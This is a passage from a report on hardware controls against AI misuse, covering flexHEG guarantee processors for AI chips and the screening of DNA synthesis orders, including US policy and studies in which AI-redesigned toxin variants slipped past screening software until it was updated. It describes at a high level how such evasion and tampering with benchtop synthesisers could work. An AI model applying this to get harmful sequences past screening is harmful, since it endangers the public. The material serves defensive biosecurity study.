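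Petrie and colleagues want an open-source design for the guarantee processor, so that rival governments can check it for back doors. They also want ways to make chips already in use tamper-evident. Petrie and Aarne turn these goals into four projects costing $10 million to $100 million in total.

| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 person-years |
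| Reliable record of what a group of chips computed | About 24 person-years |
| Automatic checks of that record against rules | 4 person-years for basic rules, 10 or more for harder ones |

The estimates add up to between 42 and about 92 person-years, or more if the harder rules prove very difficult. A modest team could do that much work in a few years, not counting the work of combining the parts. If that went smoothly, deployment could follow within an estimated two to four years. Otherwise it would have to wait for chip companies to build the system into their chips.

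Prototypes so far have mostly measured chip activity. As of April 2025, a flexHEG prototype described by Petrie and Aarne took detailed readings of a chip's power use, and two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were using existing protected environments to produce signed records of how a developer trained a model. In 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp used a power probe to distinguish training from inference, but they did not try to prevent either. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had manufactured the flexHEG or off-switch designs or tested them against physical attack.

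The proposed priorities also favour large data centres. Petrie and Aarne put the tamper-evident enclosure first and tamper resistance lower, since they expect companies to develop tamper resistance anyway to protect their model weights. Those companies keep their most valuable models in data centres, so they have little reason to pay for stronger enclosures on gaming cards.

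## Screening built into DNA synthesisers

A person who planned a biological attack with a downloaded model on an old gaming card would escape every control on AI chips described so far. But the attacker would still need biological material, and one way to get it is to have DNA made to order. The companies and machines that make DNA can check each request first, which puts the control on a physical step instead of on the earlier computation.

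### How a supplier checks an order

DNA and RNA are nucleic acids, made of units called nucleotides that biologists write as letters. A researcher who wants a particular gene sends its sequence of letters to a supplier and receives the DNA within days. Laboratories can also buy a benchtop synthesiser and make DNA themselves.

Suppliers that screen orders make two checks. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026), software first compares both the ordered DNA and the protein it codes for with a database of known pathogens and toxins. Biosecurity specialists call a stretch of DNA linked to one of these a sequence of concern. If the software finds a close match, the supplier looks into the customer's identity, institution and stated purpose before deciding whether to make the DNA.

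The second check uses information about the customer, which a processor inside an AI chip doesn't have. If a vaccine laboratory orders a dangerous sequence, the supplier can call the laboratory.

Suppliers also have far fewer requests to check. If a supplier received 10,000 orders a day and its software wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them, it would have ten false alarms a day. The same rate produced a million a day in the earlier example of a billion queries to AI models. A customer who already expects to wait days for a delivery can tolerate some delay while staff investigate.

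*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026) describes the cost of the checks as a major barrier to their wider adoption, although it cites an estimate of only £0.95 per order for checking customers who order longer sequences.

### Who has to screen

Screening began as a voluntary practice. Many of the larger suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to a common screening procedure. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive of a DNA company, asks the US government to make screening compulsory. He argues that a supplier that skips the checks may win the orders that a careful one delays or turns down. His company would benefit from a rule that also bound its rivals, but that doesn't make the problem less real. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google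 DeepMind signed an open letter that also called for compulsory screening, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

The US government long relied on advice, with its health department recommending that makers of benchtop synthesisers check sequences before synthesis and verify their customers (ASPR, *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*). A 2024 framework tied screening to federal research money, but suppliers and synthesiser makers only had to attest that they complied (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Manufacturers*, 2024).

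On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the framework with a stricter policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, describes its main terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has verified;
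- verify its customers and report flagged orders;
- keep its records for at least eight years.

NIST will also test the screening services and suppliers by trying to get past them. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The new policy requires a control inside benchtop machines, whereas the 2024 framework covered only their sale. A machine may run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This resembles an operating licence for an AI chip, with a separate permission for each job. The important difference is that the screening service sees what the machine is about to make.

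The policy doesn't cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals, unless their supplier chooses to screen everyone. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王 2026), a Chinese report on an article in *Science*, gives the reactions of several American experts. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hoped that suppliers would now screen all their customers, and thought the minimum length of 50 nucleotides left a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules apply only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but does not require it.

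Congress could extend screening to every supplier. A bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has its own bill, and NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. California is considering a similar state law.

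*Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026) lists the United States, Britain, the European Union and New Zealand as having put forward guidance or legislation. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

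According to ChinaTalk, about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, so a customer refused in one country might order from another. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could still spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to comply.

### Testing the software with redesigned proteins

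Most screening software looks for sequences that resemble known dangers. AI could weaken that method, because proteins with quite different sequences can have similar shapes and do similar things. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to wonder whether AI tools for designing proteins could change a toxin's sequence so much that the software would no longer recognise it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning.

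Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used openly available design software to generate variants of a known toxin on a computer. Working with two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, they found that existing screening did not flag the variants. They then brought in makers of screening software and other specialists, kept the work confidential, and ran a larger test that covered more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

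*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) reports that the screening tools then in use could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences, though some did better than others. The software makers updated their tools during the project, and suppliers began using the updates before publication. An earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that the updated tools caught an average of 97 percent of the variants judged most likely to work like the original protein.

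That judgement came from computer predictions, because the team did not make the hazardous proteins. Some of the 3 percent of designs that the software missed may therefore not work, and the study cannot show how many would be dangerous. Later laboratory work with harmless proteins was mildly reassuring, because it suggested that the design tools tested might not be able to change a protein enough to escape the updated software while keeping it functional.

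A 97 percent detection rate is more useful to a DNA supplier than it would be on a private computer. Someone at home can keep rewording a refused question unnoticed, but a person who orders DNA gives the supplier a name, an address and a payment. If the rate held for real orders, 97 of every 100 people who submitted such a design to a supplier with updated software would set off an alarm with their first order. Under the new US policy, the screening service would report that order to the authorities.

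A follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), tested four updated tools on short stretches of the redesigned genes. Two of the four worked reliably on stretches as short as 50 nucleotides, the length at which the new US policy starts to apply, and newer versions of the other two improved. The test somewhat favoured the software because it used only designs that at least three of the four tools had already caught at full length.

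Wittmann and colleagues conclude that the updated tools are effective against the design software now in wide use, but that better design software would defeat them. A protein that worked like a toxin but hardly resembled it would match nothing in the database. Screening would then have to predict what a sequence does, as *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) also argues. No method for doing this is ready for use, and it may be impossible to tell what a very short sequence does from its letters alone. Suppliers would also need to consider the customer and the rest of the order.

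Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), who work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity projects, take a similar view in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They say that checking only long sequences is no longer enough because of newer laboratory techniques, and that many screening procedures may need further updates to cope with AI agents. They remain optimistic but accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped.

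### Compared with controls on AI chips

Screening DNA orders meets the three conditions better than any control on AI chips can, though it has gaps in each.

| Condition | Controls on AI chips | Screening of DNA synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Proposals mostly exempt gaming cards, and millions of homes already have one | A specialised industry, but rules differ by country and customer, and old machines are exempt |
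| Recognition | Harmful and harmless uses can be the same computation | The order itself may match a known danger, but a redesigned protein may not |
| Tamper resistance | The owner can attack the chip in private | Customers of a supplier cannot reach its software, but owners of benchtop machines can attack theirs |

Screening is easier to apply widely to synthesisers than controls would be to gaming cards, because few people need to make DNA. A rule for synthesisers affects laboratories and the companies that serve them rather than millions of players. Old synthesisers without screening are a weakness, as old graphics cards would be, but there are far fewer of them. Manufacturers sell synthesisers mainly to laboratories, so a buy-back would probably also be more practical.

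An attacker will still look for a supplier that does not screen. Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 include having more than 80 percent of suppliers and machine makers screen both orders and customers, and having 90 percent of suppliers recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would face effective screening in

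0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of cases.

A buyer who knew which suppliers skipped the checks could avoid them entirely. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies and public statements to leave enough uncertainty that a malicious buyer can't easily find a weak supplier. This wouldn't work for AI chips, because a buyer can read in the specifications whether a card has a control.

Misuse is easier to recognise with a DNA synthesiser than with an AI chip because the danger lies in the product itself, and the synthesiser receives an exact description of what it is about to make. Screening for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones produces some false alarms, for example when a harmless gene comes from a regulated organism, but a supplier can resolve these by asking the customer.

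Customers who order DNA by post cannot tamper with the screening software because they have no access to it. The owner of a benchtop machine has the software in the laboratory and could try to alter it, much as the owner of an AI chip could try to alter its controls. Under the new US policy, taking the machine offline would not unlock it, because it needs authorisation before each job beyond a limited offline allowance. It is less clear whether the lock would withstand a skilled attack. Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop machines necessary to their goals, but as far as they can tell, nobody works on securing them full time.

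### A guarantee processor in the machine

FlexHEG designers Aarne and Petrie briefly propose strengthening the lock by building their guarantee processor into laboratory equipment such as DNA synthesisers, where it would block sequences known to occur in extremely dangerous pathogens. They also suggest that biology laboratories could use the processor to prove, without revealing their research, that they are not training powerful AI models on dangerous data, but they think blocking dangerous sequences could be the more powerful use.

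They don't work out a design, but the idea suits a synthesiser better than it suits an AI chip. The synthesiser's processor could compare each job with a stored list, which takes much less computing power than interpreting a chatbot conversation. The check would also work offline, and companies would not have to send their unpublished sequences to an outside service.

The stored list would go out of date as screening software improved, so the machine would need regular updates. The list would also need protection, because an owner who extracted it would learn what the processor screened for. Laboratories with a good reason to study dangerous pathogens would need a permit that the machine could check, whereas an outside screening service can settle such cases by telephone.

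### Other materials and other attacks

DNA synthesis is only one route to a biological weapon. Gronvall notes that there are many ways to modify DNA without making it from scratch, and considers screening one tool among many. She would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would also help in a natural epidemic. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on other physical steps, such as contract laboratories, automated laboratories and supplies of live pathogens.

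Puri proposes that officials apply the same approach more generally, by identifying the raw materials and datasets that different AI-assisted attacks would need and putting strong safeguards around them. Governments already do this for some ordinary materials. The European Union restricts public sales of certain chemicals that people have used in home-made bombs, and a bomb-maker needs those chemicals whether the recipe came from a chatbot or a book. Puri admits that identifying the critical materials and datasets would be difficult, and that protecting them would take money and cooperation between many industries.

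Lack of laboratory skill is another obstacle, but AI may lower it. SecureBio and RAND analysed records from a 2025 experiment in which language models did not improve novices' laboratory work. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary of the analysis, the models often gave wrong advice, so inexperience was not the only thing that held the novices back. Models have improved since then, and the obstacle will shrink as their advice gets better, which makes the control on materials more important.

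Screening DNA orders can't stop misuse that a criminal can carry out entirely from a computer, such as the fraud and propaganda in Puri's study or an attack on a company's network.
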